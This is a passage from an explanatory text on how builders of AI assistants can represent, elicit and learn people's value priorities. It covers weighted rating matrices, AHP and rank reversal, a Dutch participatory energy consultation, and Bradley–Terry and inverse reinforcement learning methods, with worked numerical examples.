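In the paper's example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. The values are power, tradition and safety, and ratings run from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Friend 2 gives power and tradition a weight of 0.2 each and safety 0.6. The last column shows his ratings multiplied by these weights and added together.

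| Option | Power (0.2) | Tradition (0.2) | Safety (0.6) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 3.6 |
| Car sharing | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 + 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.4 |

Car sharing ranks first. Friend 2 rates it low on power because it does not let him choose where to go at any moment. He is used to carpooling, so it counts as traditional for him, and he considers it safer because he does not think he drives well.

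A change in either the weights or the ratings can reverse the result. The car is four points ahead on power and two points behind on each of the other values, so it wins if the weight on power exceeds one third. It could also win if friend 2 took driving lessons and raised the car's safety rating from 3 to 5. The car would then score 4.8, even though his priorities hadn't changed. An assistant that stored only his weights would not detect the change in his rating.

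The ratings also mix interpretations of a value with factual beliefs. "Carpooling is traditional" depends on what friend 2 means by tradition, which could be his own habits or his society's customs. "I don't drive well" is a factual belief that a driving test could correct. The matrix records both only as numbers, so a builder who wants to keep the ratings up to date has to store the reasons too.

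A coarser matrix is easier to fill in but loses information. In a study of 876 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used matrices that contain a 1 if a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 otherwise, so they cannot show that a wind farm harms the landscape. It also matters where the ratings come from. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* mentions both expert assessment and bottom-up aggregation as ways to establish which choices promote a value, which is a separate task from estimating the weights.

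### Other ways to record what a value means

Abia and colleagues represent each value v by two judgment functions that give scores from −1 to 1. The function v⁺(a, c) scores performing action a in context c, and v⁻(a, c) scores not performing it. In their example, somebody witnesses a road accident. Under benevolence, helping has a positive score and not helping has a negative one, perhaps 0.8 and −0.9.

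The two judgments must satisfy v⁺(a, c) × v⁻(a, c) ≤ 0, so doing something and not doing it cannot both be good, or both be bad, under the same value. Here the product is −0.72, which is allowed. A product of zero is also allowed, so the model can represent generosity beyond duty. For example, giving a stranger one's umbrella might score 0.6 and keeping it 0. But the rule excludes some real dilemmas. Someone may feel that telling a friend a painful truth is unkind and that hiding it is also unkind. The builder then has to drop one of these judgments or divide kindness into two values.

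This encoding suits decisions in which doing nothing has its own moral significance, and it makes the context explicit. However, it needs more data. With three values and two actions, it requires twelve numbers for every context, compared with six in friend 2's matrix.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, need less information from people because they record the meaning of each value as a weak order, a ranking of the options that allows ties. Friend 2 would only have to say that the car is better for power and that sharing is better for tradition and safety. But the model has to turn these rankings into numbers to combine them with weights, and many different numbers fit the same rankings. Suppose the model gives the car 7 for power and 4 for safety, gives sharing 1 for power, and leaves the other ratings as they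 were. The three rankings and their weights are unchanged, but the car now scores 4.4 and sharing 4.2.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a neural network to learn the weights people give to different values, and one of their results shows how a loosely defined value can distort those weights. Their data covered 388 Swiss travellers, who each chose between two train routes nine times, and they assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both counts, they let the network determine which was more comfortable. When they fitted one value system to all the travellers, the network put almost all the weight on comfort and still reproduced about 81% of the choices. The researchers suspect that it did so by using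 the undefined cases to fit the data. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever predicted the choices, and its high weight does not show that travellers were indifferent to time and money.

Osman and d'Inverno tie values to conditions that a computer can check. Their value taxonomy is a network that runs from general concepts to more specific ones and ends, where possible, in properties. Each concept or property can have a number that gives its importance. They developed the example of fairness with users of uHelp, an app for requesting and offering help with everyday tasks.

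A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, meaning that members should not ask for more help than they volunteer. An app's developers can check this by counting requests and offers, but they have to decide whether to count offers that nobody accepts. Suppose a member has asked for help four times and offered it six times, but others have accepted only two of her offers. She passes if the app counts every offer, but if it counts only accepted offers, she fails and the app stops her from asking for help because others accepted too few of her offers.

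In another community, volunteers support older people. Its members understood fairness as an equal division of work among the volunteers, not as balanced give and take, because they wanted older people to feel free to ask for help without giving anything back. The corresponding property requires the difference between the actual distribution of tasks and an equal one to stay below a threshold. The taxonomy can hold both meanings of fairness. For this community, the properties about give and take have an importance of 0, and the property about equal workloads has an importance of 0.9.

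Osman and d'Inverno require a general concept's importance to be an average of the importance of the items directly below it, so it never exceeds the highest or falls below the lowest. The builder still has to decide whether to count items with zero importance. If the two items below a concept have importance 0.8 and 0, the concept gets 0.4 if the builder counts the zero and 0.8 otherwise.

The great advantage of properties is that they apply to situations nobody has rated, unlike a matrix of ratings for known options. The disadvantage is that engineers write the properties, while the community agrees only on the concepts. A user who approves of "balanced give and take" may not approve of counting only accepted offers, so the builder should show users what each property would permit and forbid.

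### Personal and shared interpretations

An assistant with one user can adopt that user's interpretation. When a system serves several people, its builder has to decide whether each may keep a personal interpretation or all must use a shared one. The two people who both rank security first but disagree about guns show the difficulty with personal interpretations. If one rates carrying a gun at +1 for security and the other at −1, a group model that averages their ratings still ranks security first but gives carrying a gun a 0. Both people would recognise the ranking as their own, but not the model's interpretation of security.

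When people share an interpretation of a value, the builder can compare their priorities directly. But the builder must collect those priorities after fixing the definition. If the builder redefines security as fewer deaths from firearms but keeps the earlier rankings, the supporter of gun ownership who ranked security first will appear to put gun control first.

Abia and colleagues recommend personal interpretations where people differ slightly and shared ones where they hold opposing views. Personal interpretations make the list easier to draw up, since people need to agree only on labels, but the builder must then estimate everyone's judgments as well as their priorities. Shared interpretations leave only the priorities to estimate, but they make the initial task harder and may leave some people's views out of the model. Shared interpretations work best where a value has a measurable criterion,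 such as fuel consumption for the sustainability of a driving route.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend shared interpretations on sociological grounds, arguing that people who grow up in the same society learn what its values mean and differ mainly in which values they endorse. Their experiment does not test this claim, because the researchers derived the meanings of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort from the routes' features without asking the travellers. The network reproduced those meanings perfectly. The gun example suggests that the assumption is safer for train journeys than for contested political values.

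### Splitting a value or leaving it out

One remedy for opposing interpretations is to replace the disputed value with two. Abia and colleagues suggest dividing security into private security and public security. Suppose both people accept that carrying a gun scores +0.8 for private security and −0.8 for public security. The supporter of gun ownership gives these values weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so carrying a gun scores 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32. The supporter of gun control reverses the weights and gets −0.32. The model now correctly represents their disagreement as one about priorities.

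The split works only if they accept the same two scores. If one of them believes that a gun endangers its owner, they also disagree about a fact, and renaming the values won't settle that. In a longer list of values, the builder also has to divide the old weight on security between the two new values, because giving each the full weight would double security's influence.

The other remedy is to leave out values that people interpret too differently. The builder measures the spread of people's judgments, for example by their variance, and excludes a value from the group's model if the spread exceeds a threshold. Suppose four people judge carrying a gun at 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.9 for security. The variance is about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude security. If they judge it at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for tradition, the variance is 0.005, so tradition stays in the model.

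Leaving the value out avoids a meaningless average, but it can remove the value everyone ranks first from the decision where it matters most. Decisions about guns, for example, might then rest on tradition alone. Omission is therefore more defensible when the value has little bearing on the decision. When the value is central, the builder can split it or, as Abia and colleagues also suggest, build separate models for groups who interpret it alike.

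## Asking people how important each value is

After choosing a list of values, the builder of an AI assistant still needs to know how important each one is to each person. The builder can ask people directly, or infer this from their choices and the reasons they give.

### Four direct questions

Suppose the list for the lunch assistant is health, low cost and fast service. The table compares four ways of asking the user how important each one is.

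| Method | Effort | Information | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each value from 0 to 10 | One easy answer per value | A rough level for each value | High ratings for everything; people use the scale differently |
| Rank the values | Easy for a short list, tiring for a long one | Order only | Arbitrary positions in the middle; forced differences between equals |
| Divide 100 points among the values | One answer, but every change affects the rest | Shares of importance | Round numbers, equal splits, zeros for minor values |
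| Say how many times as important one value is as another | One answer per pair | Ratios, with a check on consistency | Exaggerated ratios; fatigue |

Users can rate values quickly because they never have to choose between them, but this also makes the ratings hard to use as weights. If a user rates health 9, cost 8 and speed 7, dividing each rating by the total of 24 gives weights of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. These similar weights may reflect her habit of giving high marks more than her priorities. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires commonly subtract each respondent's average rating from her answers, which here leaves +1, 0 and −1. This removes the effect of the habit, but the assistant still can't work out how many euros one point is worth.

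A ranking forces the user to choose between values, but it doesn't show how much more important one value is than another. The order health, cost, speed fits weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 as well as weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which could lead to very different choices of lunch. One common formula averages all the weights that fit the order. For three values, it gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 to every user with the same ranking.

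Dividing points yields individual weights but requires some arithmetic. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) quotes a participant in a Dutch consultation, described below, who thought distributing points was "a bit difficult for many people" and would have preferred a more intuitive questionnaire.

Pairwise questions need the most answers. A list of n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three values need 3 questions, five need 10 and eighteen need 153. The extra answers are partly redundant, so the builder can check them against each other. With any of the four methods, the builder should state the range of health or price, as in swing weighting.

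### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) in the 1970s to turn pairwise comparisons into weights. *My part is bigger than yours* (Kułakowski and Szybowski, 2024) calls it the best-known and most criticised method of this kind. For one person and one list of values, it has four steps.

The user compares each pair of values on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means the two values are equally important, while 3, 5, 7 and 9 mean one is moderately, strongly, very strongly or extremely more important than the other. Even numbers are for judgments in between. For example, a user might rate health over cost at 3, health over speed at 5 and cost over speed at 2.

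Each answer goes into a matrix, and its reciprocal goes into the cell for the reverse comparison. If someone rates health as three times as important as cost, then cost is entered as one third as important as health.

| | Health | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Speed | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

**Calculating the weights.** One method takes the geometric mean of each row, which for three entries is the cube root of their product. The health row gives ∛15 ≈ 2.466, the cost row ∛(2/3) ≈ 0.874 and the speed row ∛(1/10) ≈ 0.464. Dividing each by their sum, 3.804, gives weights of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. Saaty's method uses the principal eigenvector, a set of positive weights. Multiplying the matrix by these weights scales them all by the same factor, λ. The two methods always agree for three values, but with four or more they can differ slightly if the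 answers are inconsistent.

**Checking consistency.** If health is three times as important as cost and cost is twice as important as speed, health should be six times as important as speed, but the user said five. If her answers were perfectly consistent, λ would equal the number of values, n = 3. Here it is about 3.0037, so the consistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1), is about 0.0018. Dividing this by the average index of randomly filled matrices of the same size, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three values, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable, and hers is well below this limit.

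Her answers would also have passed the consistency check if she had rated health over speed at any value from 3 to 9, and the weight on health would then have ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. A low consistency ratio therefore doesn't mean the weights are precise. It also doesn't mean they are true, since a user can be perfectly consistent about priorities she doesn't act on.

The scale can also cause people to fail the consistency check. Someone who considers health strongly more important than cost, and cost strongly more important than speed, answers 5 both times. Consistency would require 25 for health over speed, but the scale ends at 9, and even answering 9 gives a ratio of 0.101, just over the limit. Their judgments may still be consistent, because AHP converts "strongly" into "five times", which may not be what they meant.

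### Rank reversal

In its full form, AHP also scores the options by comparing them in pairs under each value. The most serious objection to this step is that adding a copy of an existing option can change the ranking of the others, as the operational researchers Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983.

The effect can occur even with a small menu. Suppose health and cheapness have equal weights, the salad is four times as good as the pizza for health, and the pizza is three times as good as the salad for cheapness. AHP scales each value's scores to sum to 1 across the menu. Now suppose the canteen opens a second counter selling the same salad at the same price.

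| Menu | Dish | Health | Cheapness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One salad | Salad | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| | Pizza | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| Two identical salads | Each salad | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| | Pizza | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.356 |

The assistant switches to pizza because of a second counter that makes no difference to the user. The salad now shares its health score with its copy and drops from 0.80 to 0.44, while the pizza's score for cheapness drops only from 0.75 to 0.60.

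Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that some reversals are legitimate, because an option can lose appeal when it stops being rare. Someone who chooses a hat because it is distinctive may reasonably change her mind when she sees a shelf full of them. That is a fair point, but distinctiveness is then one of her values and belongs on the list. The hat example gives the builder no reason to let copies of an option affect a choice of lunch.

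The technical reply is more useful. In AHP's "ideal" mode, which follows a correction that Belton and Gear proposed, the best option under each value scores 1 and the others score in proportion to it. The salad then gets (1 + 1/3)/2 ≈ 0.67 and the pizza (1/4 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.63, with or without the second counter. But a new dish that is best under some value can still reverse the ranking. If the kitchen adds a bowl that is twice as healthy as the salad and scores one ninth as much as the pizza for cheapness, the salad falls to 0.42 and the pizza to 0.56. The bowl scores slightly less than the pizza, so the assistant switches from the salad to the pizza because of a dish it doesn't order.

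The builder can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as the best and worst level of health or price, so that no dish's score depends on the rest of the menu. The builder can then use AHP to weight the values and the fixed scales to score the dishes. For a group, the builder can average either the members' comparisons or the weights derived from them, which is one of the rules to choose when combining people's judgments.

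### Points and reasons in a Dutch energy consultation

Direct questions assume that people can compare values in the abstract. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, argue that choosing among concrete options is easier and more revealing. In April and May 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, whose residents' opinions the Axies team also used, asked for such choices through a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online survey in which people divide a budget of points among policies and explain their choices.

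TU Delft reported that 1,376 residents took part. The organisers recruited them through newspapers, social media, a market research agency and letters to 10,000 households. Each participant divided 100 points among six directions for energy policy, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens and presented with arguments for and against. For example, they argued that leaving matters to the market would cost residents little but might scatter installations across the landscape. Participants could then explain why they had given points to each option they chose.

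On average, municipal leadership received 29 points and residents' own initiatives 22. Making the region an energy provider for the whole country received only 5, and 58% of participants gave it no points. These figures describe preferences among policies. A resident who gives 30 points to municipal leadership may want someone to take charge, or may expect the municipality to waste less money.

In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), four annotators read 3,229 motivations written by 876 people and marked the values in them. The annotators agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept the five that appeared at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They wanted to rank these five for each participant.

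They started with a shared table of 1s and 0s. A value gets a 1 for an option if at least 20 motivations for that option mention it. Leadership, for example, appears 349 times in motivations for the municipal option and only 3 times in motivations for becoming a national provider. The table below shows the version from a later study by Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, together with the points of one imaginary resident.

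| Policy option | Points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality takes the lead | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Residents do it themselves | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The market decides | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus on storage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
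| Energy provider for the Netherlands | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **100** | **90** | **80** | **80** | **70** |

Each value's score is the sum of the points the resident gave to the options marked 1 for it. Nature and landscape, for example, gets 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Cost-effectiveness is marked 1 for every option, so it gets all 100 points however the resident distributes them. On this evidence alone, every resident of Súdwest-Fryslân would rank cost-effectiveness first or tied for first.

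### Three corrections from written motivations

Siebert and colleagues use the motivations to adapt the shared table to each resident. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. If a resident's values guided her choice, she should mention them when she explains it. The three corrections therefore give priority to the motivations where they conflict with the points.

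The simplest correction breaks ties. For the imaginary resident, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If one of her motivations mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, cooperation ranks higher. Her final order is then cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation, leadership, and self-determination.

Another correction applies when a resident mentions a value that her points rank below others. Suppose a resident gives 30 points to the municipality, 40 to residents, 10 to the market and 20 to storage. She gives a motivation only for storage, and it mentions only cooperation. Her initial scores are 100 for cost-effectiveness, 90 each for nature and self-determination, and 80 each for leadership and cooperation. The correction changes the 1s for storage to 0s for the three higher-ranked values, on the assumption that they had nothing to do with her choice of storage.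 Cost-effectiveness falls to 80, and nature and self-determination fall to 70. Cooperation now ties with cost-effectiveness and leadership, and the tie-breaker puts it first.

Cooperation gains no points from this, because the original procedure only removes 1s. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the correction as also giving the mentioned value a 1, which would raise cooperation to 100. That seems closer to what the resident wrote, since she named cooperation as her reason for supporting storage.

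The remaining correction compares motivations for different options. Suppose the resident in the table justifies municipal leadership with the value of leadership, and residents' initiatives with self-determination. The table links both values to both options, so her first motivation suggests that leadership matters more to her and her second suggests the opposite. The correction removes each value from the option that she justified with the other. Leadership keeps its 1s for the municipal and market options and drops from 80 to 40 points, while self-determination drops from 70 to 40. The two values are then tied, and the tie-breaker cannot separate them because she mentioned both.

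All three corrections treat not mentioning a value as evidence that it did not matter, which is risky when people write only a line or two in an online form. One example is the fairness of the energy transition, which is not among the five values in the model. Researchers at TU Delft found that participants often raised it when asked about their concerns but seldom when explaining their points, perhaps because they thought none of the six options was fairer than the others.

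Reasons against an option are even harder to capture, because participants wrote motivations only for options they gave points to. Some residents feared that supplying the whole country would ruin the landscape. If a resident gives that option no points for this reason, her choice adds nothing to her score for nature and landscape. Because the table marks nature as a reason *for* the option, she would have scored higher on nature by supporting it.

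### How well the estimates matched human readers

Two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' points and motivations, without seeing the estimated rankings, and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They made 1,047 comparisons, all on pairs of values that the estimation methods ranked differently, and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both evaluators gave a definite answer on 269 comparisons and agreed on only 122 of these (45%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.247.

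On those 122, the three corrections together matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as points alone, according to the later study by Liscio, Siebert and colleagues. Siebert and colleagues had originally reported a factor of 3.31. The later study changed one entry in the starting table and applied each correction to the table produced by the previous one. Either change may explain the lower figure.

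Most of the improvement came from using the motivations. Counting how often a resident mentioned each value did almost as well as the full combination. The correction for mentioned values that rank too low also did well on its own. Breaking ties changed few rankings, and the correction for conflicting motivations did slightly worse than points alone. The choice of evidence had a large effect on the results. On average, leadership came last when the ranking used only points and first when it used only motivations.

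It is less clear that the corrected rankings are closer to what residents care about. The evaluators read the same motivations that the corrections used, which gave an advantage to methods that favour motivations. Nobody asked the residents whether their rankings were right. The evaluators also disagreed often, so the comparison rests on the minority of cases that two evaluators interpreted alike. Any errors in these estimates carry over into other work that uses them. Lera-Leri and colleagues combine the estimates into a ranking for the whole municipality, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use them to test a method for reaching agreements.

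### Choosing whom to ask again

Four people annotated the motivations by hand, which would be slow in a larger consultation. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues trained a language model to label the values in each text and proposed asking some participants whether the labels on their texts were correct. They would use the answers to correct the labels and retrain the model. Since few people have time for follow-up questions, the researchers wanted to start with the most informative participants, and chose those whose value ranking based on points differed most from the one based on motivations.

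They measured the difference between the two rankings with the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for each pair of values that the rankings order in opposite ways and 1 for each pair that is tied in only one of them. For five values the maximum is 20.

The researchers tested the strategy in a simulation, using the annotators' stored labels in place of participants' replies. The model started with labels from 10% of the available participants and received labels from another 39 at each step. For comparison, the researchers ran one version that selected participants at random and another that selected the individual texts about which the model was least certain.

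All three strategies improved the model quickly. With about 30% of the motivations, its F1 score came close to the 0.64 it reached with all of them. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false labels, and the best possible score is 1. But choosing the most inconsistent participants did no better than choosing participants at random, for either the labels or the estimated rankings.

One likely reason is that the strategy favoured people who had written little. A resident who writes a single short motivation mentions one or two values, so all the others tie in the ranking based on her motivations. That ranking is then far from the one based on her points, even if she hasn't contradicted herself. Large distances were also common (the average distance was 8), so they did little to distinguish one resident from another.

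Follow-up questions may still be useful. In the simulation, more correct labels improved the estimates, whoever supplied them, and real participants could do more than confirm labels. The researchers suggest letting them correct the estimated ranking or revise their points. The resident who wrote only about cooperation could then say whether she had forgotten to mention cost or did not care about it.

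## Learning one person's priorities from choices

An assistant that orders lunch every day builds a record of its user's choices without asking her anything. To turn that record into weights, the assistant's builder has to assume how her choices depend on her priorities, because she will not choose the same way every time. The most common assumption in this field is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores.

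### Deriving the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose the salad and the pizza have fixed scores u(A) and u(B) for the user. Each day, passing influences such as mood, hunger or inattention add a random amount to each score, and she chooses the dish with the higher total. Economists call this a random utility model. If the random amounts are e for the salad and e′ for the pizza, she chooses the salad when u(A) + e > u(B) + e′, or equivalently when e′ < d + e, where d = u(A) − u(B).

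The Bradley–Terry model follows if the two amounts are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance of a value below x is then F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), and the density is f(x) = e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). If the salad's random amount happens to be x, the user chooses the salad with probability F(x + d). Averaging over all possible values of x gives

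P(A over B) = ∫ f(x) F(x + d) dx = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x) (1 + e^(−d))) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) from 0 to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The result is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that other kinds of noise lead to other curves. Normally distributed noise, for example, gives a curve of almost the same shape, but its formula is less simple.

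### Fitting weights to eight lunches

Suppose the user's score for a dish is a × health − b × price, where a is the weight on one health point and b is the weight on one euro. The pizza still has a health score of 4 and costs six euros. On four days the alternative was the salad, and on four other days it was a curry with a health score of 5. Both cost nine euros.

| Choice | Extra health points | Extra price | Healthier dish chosen |
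|---|---|---|---|
| Salad or pizza | 3 | €3 | 3 times out of 4 |
| Curry or pizza | 1 | €3 | 1 time out of 4 |

The model gives the salad a lead of 3a − 3b and the curry a lead of a − 3b. If p and q are the resulting chances that she takes the salad and the curry, the probability of her eight choices is

L(a, b) = p³(1 − p) × q(1 − q)³.

This is the likelihood, and the best-fitting weights maximize it. It is largest at p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, the proportions in her record. Odds of three to one correspond to a lead of ln 3, or about 1.10, so 3a − 3b = 1.10 and a − 3b = −1.10, which gives a ≈ 1.10 and b ≈ 0.73. One health point is therefore worth 1.10/0.73, or about €1.50, to her. Over a health range of ten points and a price range of ten euros, these values match the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 used earlier.

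Eight choices are weak evidence. Under the fitted weights, her record is only 2.8 times as probable as it would be if she had tossed a coin each day. If she had taken the salad twice instead of three times, a health point would have been valued at €1.00. If she had taken it all four times, there would be no best fit, because larger weights would always bring p closer to 1. Programs usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights.

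When there are many different pairs of dishes, a computer has to search for the best weights, usually by minimising the logistic loss. Halpern and colleagues identify this loss as the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Each choice adds log(1 + exp(−lead)) to the loss, where the lead is the chosen dish's score minus the other's. When the features of the dishes are known, the search cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

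### What the size of the weights means

A colleague who faces the same choices takes the salad 90% of the time and the curry 10%. His fitted weights are 2.20 and 1.46, both exactly twice the user's, so he puts the same price on a health point. His weights may be larger because he cares more about what he eats or because he reads the menu more carefully.

The standard model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, allows for both explanations. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best option more reliably. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in utility multiplied by β. The choices determine only the product, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility. The ratio of two weights is therefore meaningful,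 but their size reflects both how strong the person's preferences are and how consistently she chooses.

Consistency also depends on how easy the options are to compare. If two counters sell the same sandwich at prices twenty cents apart, the user will almost always buy the cheaper one. With a price weight of 0.73 per euro, the model predicts she will do so only 54% of the time. If the builder includes many such choices in the data, the fitted weight on price will rise, even though the user cares no more about money than before.

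*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) deals with a related problem by replacing the single β with a separate one for each feature in each question. A β of zero means the person did not attend to that feature. If the user took the pizza without looking at the prices, setting the β for price to zero keeps her choice from affecting the estimated weight for price. But the system has to guess what she attended to, and a wrong guess also distorts the weights.

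### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Many tasks, such as driving to work, require a series of decisions. Researchers usually model them as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each outcome of an action, and a reward for each step. Reinforcement learning starts from the rewards and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for rewards that would make it the best, or nearly the best, available.

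Suppose the user walks past the canteen and through a park to a café every day. She may like the café's food, enjoy the park or dislike the canteen's noise, and a reward function based on any of these would explain her route. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, because every route would then be equally good. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simpler example, in which someone always chooses option a over b and c. Her choices provide no evidence about whether she prefers b or c, which the assistant will need to know once a runs out.

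Observing her in more situations can narrow down the possible rewards. If the park closes and she still walks to the café, taking the road instead, the park was probably not her reason for going. Algorithms also add criteria for choosing among the remaining rewards. Maximum-entropy methods, for example, match the observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible about how the person acts.

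Observing more of her choices does not settle how rational she is. In Boltzmann's formula, reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same. The eight lunches are therefore equally consistent with a user who likes health and saving money and with one who dislikes both and tends to choose what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out such an anti-rational person.

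A person's choices can often be explained by either her preferences or her biases. Someone who works until midnight every evening may love her job, or she may find it hard to stop. If an assistant's builder assumes that she acts nearly optimally, the assistant will infer that she values working late and may fill her evenings with work. The builder could add known human biases to the model, but any missing bias would still distort the result. A program could also learn her biases along with her preferences, but it would need some constraint on what mistakes people make, which observed choices alone cannot supply.

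### Learning what values mean and how an agent weighs them

The café example has rewards but no explicit values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents*, by Holgado-Sánchez (who also led the study of Swiss train travellers) and three colleagues, splits the learning into two stages so that the result is readable. The program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, then how one agent combines the values. They assume that the list of values is known, that a sequence of steps serves a value to the extent that its individual steps do, and that an agent's overall score is a weighted sum with no negative weights. They also assume that agents choose by their values, with other motives only breaking ties.

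The program learns the meaning of a value from pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Each pair comes with a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much better one trajectory serves the value, not how often people would choose it. The number comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, so 0.73 means that one trajectory is better by one unit. The program needs these degrees because many different scores would fit a plain ranking, as in the car-sharing example. The researchers prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data, a perfect fit recovers their true scores apart from a constant, which does not change any weighted ranking. With real people, experts could rate each trajectory on a scale, and the same formula would convert each pair of ratings into a degree.

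The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with arbitrary weights and computes how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares how often that agent and the real agent take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise, choosing among seven actions in 1,200 possible states. Its values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives even under dangerous conditions). In Roadworld, a driver crosses a network of 714 road segments based on a map of Shanghai. The driver's values are sustainability (low fuel consumption), comfort (higher on slower roads) and efficiency (short travel time).

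For each value, the program learned from 10,000 pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times. They combined the learned meanings with various known weights and checked how well the combinations ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories. The rankings were correct for about 99% of the pairs in Firefighters and all of them in Roadworld.

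They next estimated the weights of six firefighters and ten drivers. For five of these agents, the table shows the share of random pairs that the complete learned model ranked as the agent would.

| Agent | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| Firefighter | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.601, 0.401 | 99.6% |
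| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| Driver | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Driver | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The last driver does not care about sustainability at all, but the program gave it a weight of 0.148. The learned policy still chose the same routes as the driver, apart from ties. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a weight on one can have the same effect as a weight on the other. Even the driver with equal weights took routes with the same average scores as the last driver's, to two decimal places: −6.80 for sustainability, −8.99 for comfort and −4.82 for efficiency.

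If the assistant only has to choose routes on these roads, the error in the weights is harmless. The error matters if the builder presents the weights as the driver's values, or if time and fuel no longer rise and fall together, for example on a fast road with a steep climb. The 5% of random pairs that the model ranked wrongly already include routes the driver would never have taken.

These results show what the method can do when its assumptions hold. The simulated agents maximised a weighted sum, and the program calculated their action frequencies directly from their policies instead of estimating them from a limited number of trips. A real driver's record would be shorter and would include detours for reasons unrelated to the three values.

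Like the train study, the method relies on a shared interpretation of each value. The researchers find this plausible for some settings, such as medicine, but accept that it can fail in multicultural societies. If a driver finds motorways relaxing but the program rates them as uncomfortable, it will give comfort too little weight when she chooses them.

### Choosing the next question

An assistant can ask the user to make informative choices instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose it knows that a health point is worth between €1 and €2 to her. It could ask whether she would pay €3 more for a dish with two more health points. If she says yes, a point is worth at least €1.50 to her, and if she says no, it is worth at most €1.50. With perfectly reliable answers, each such question halves the range, so five questions narrow it from €1 to about three cents.

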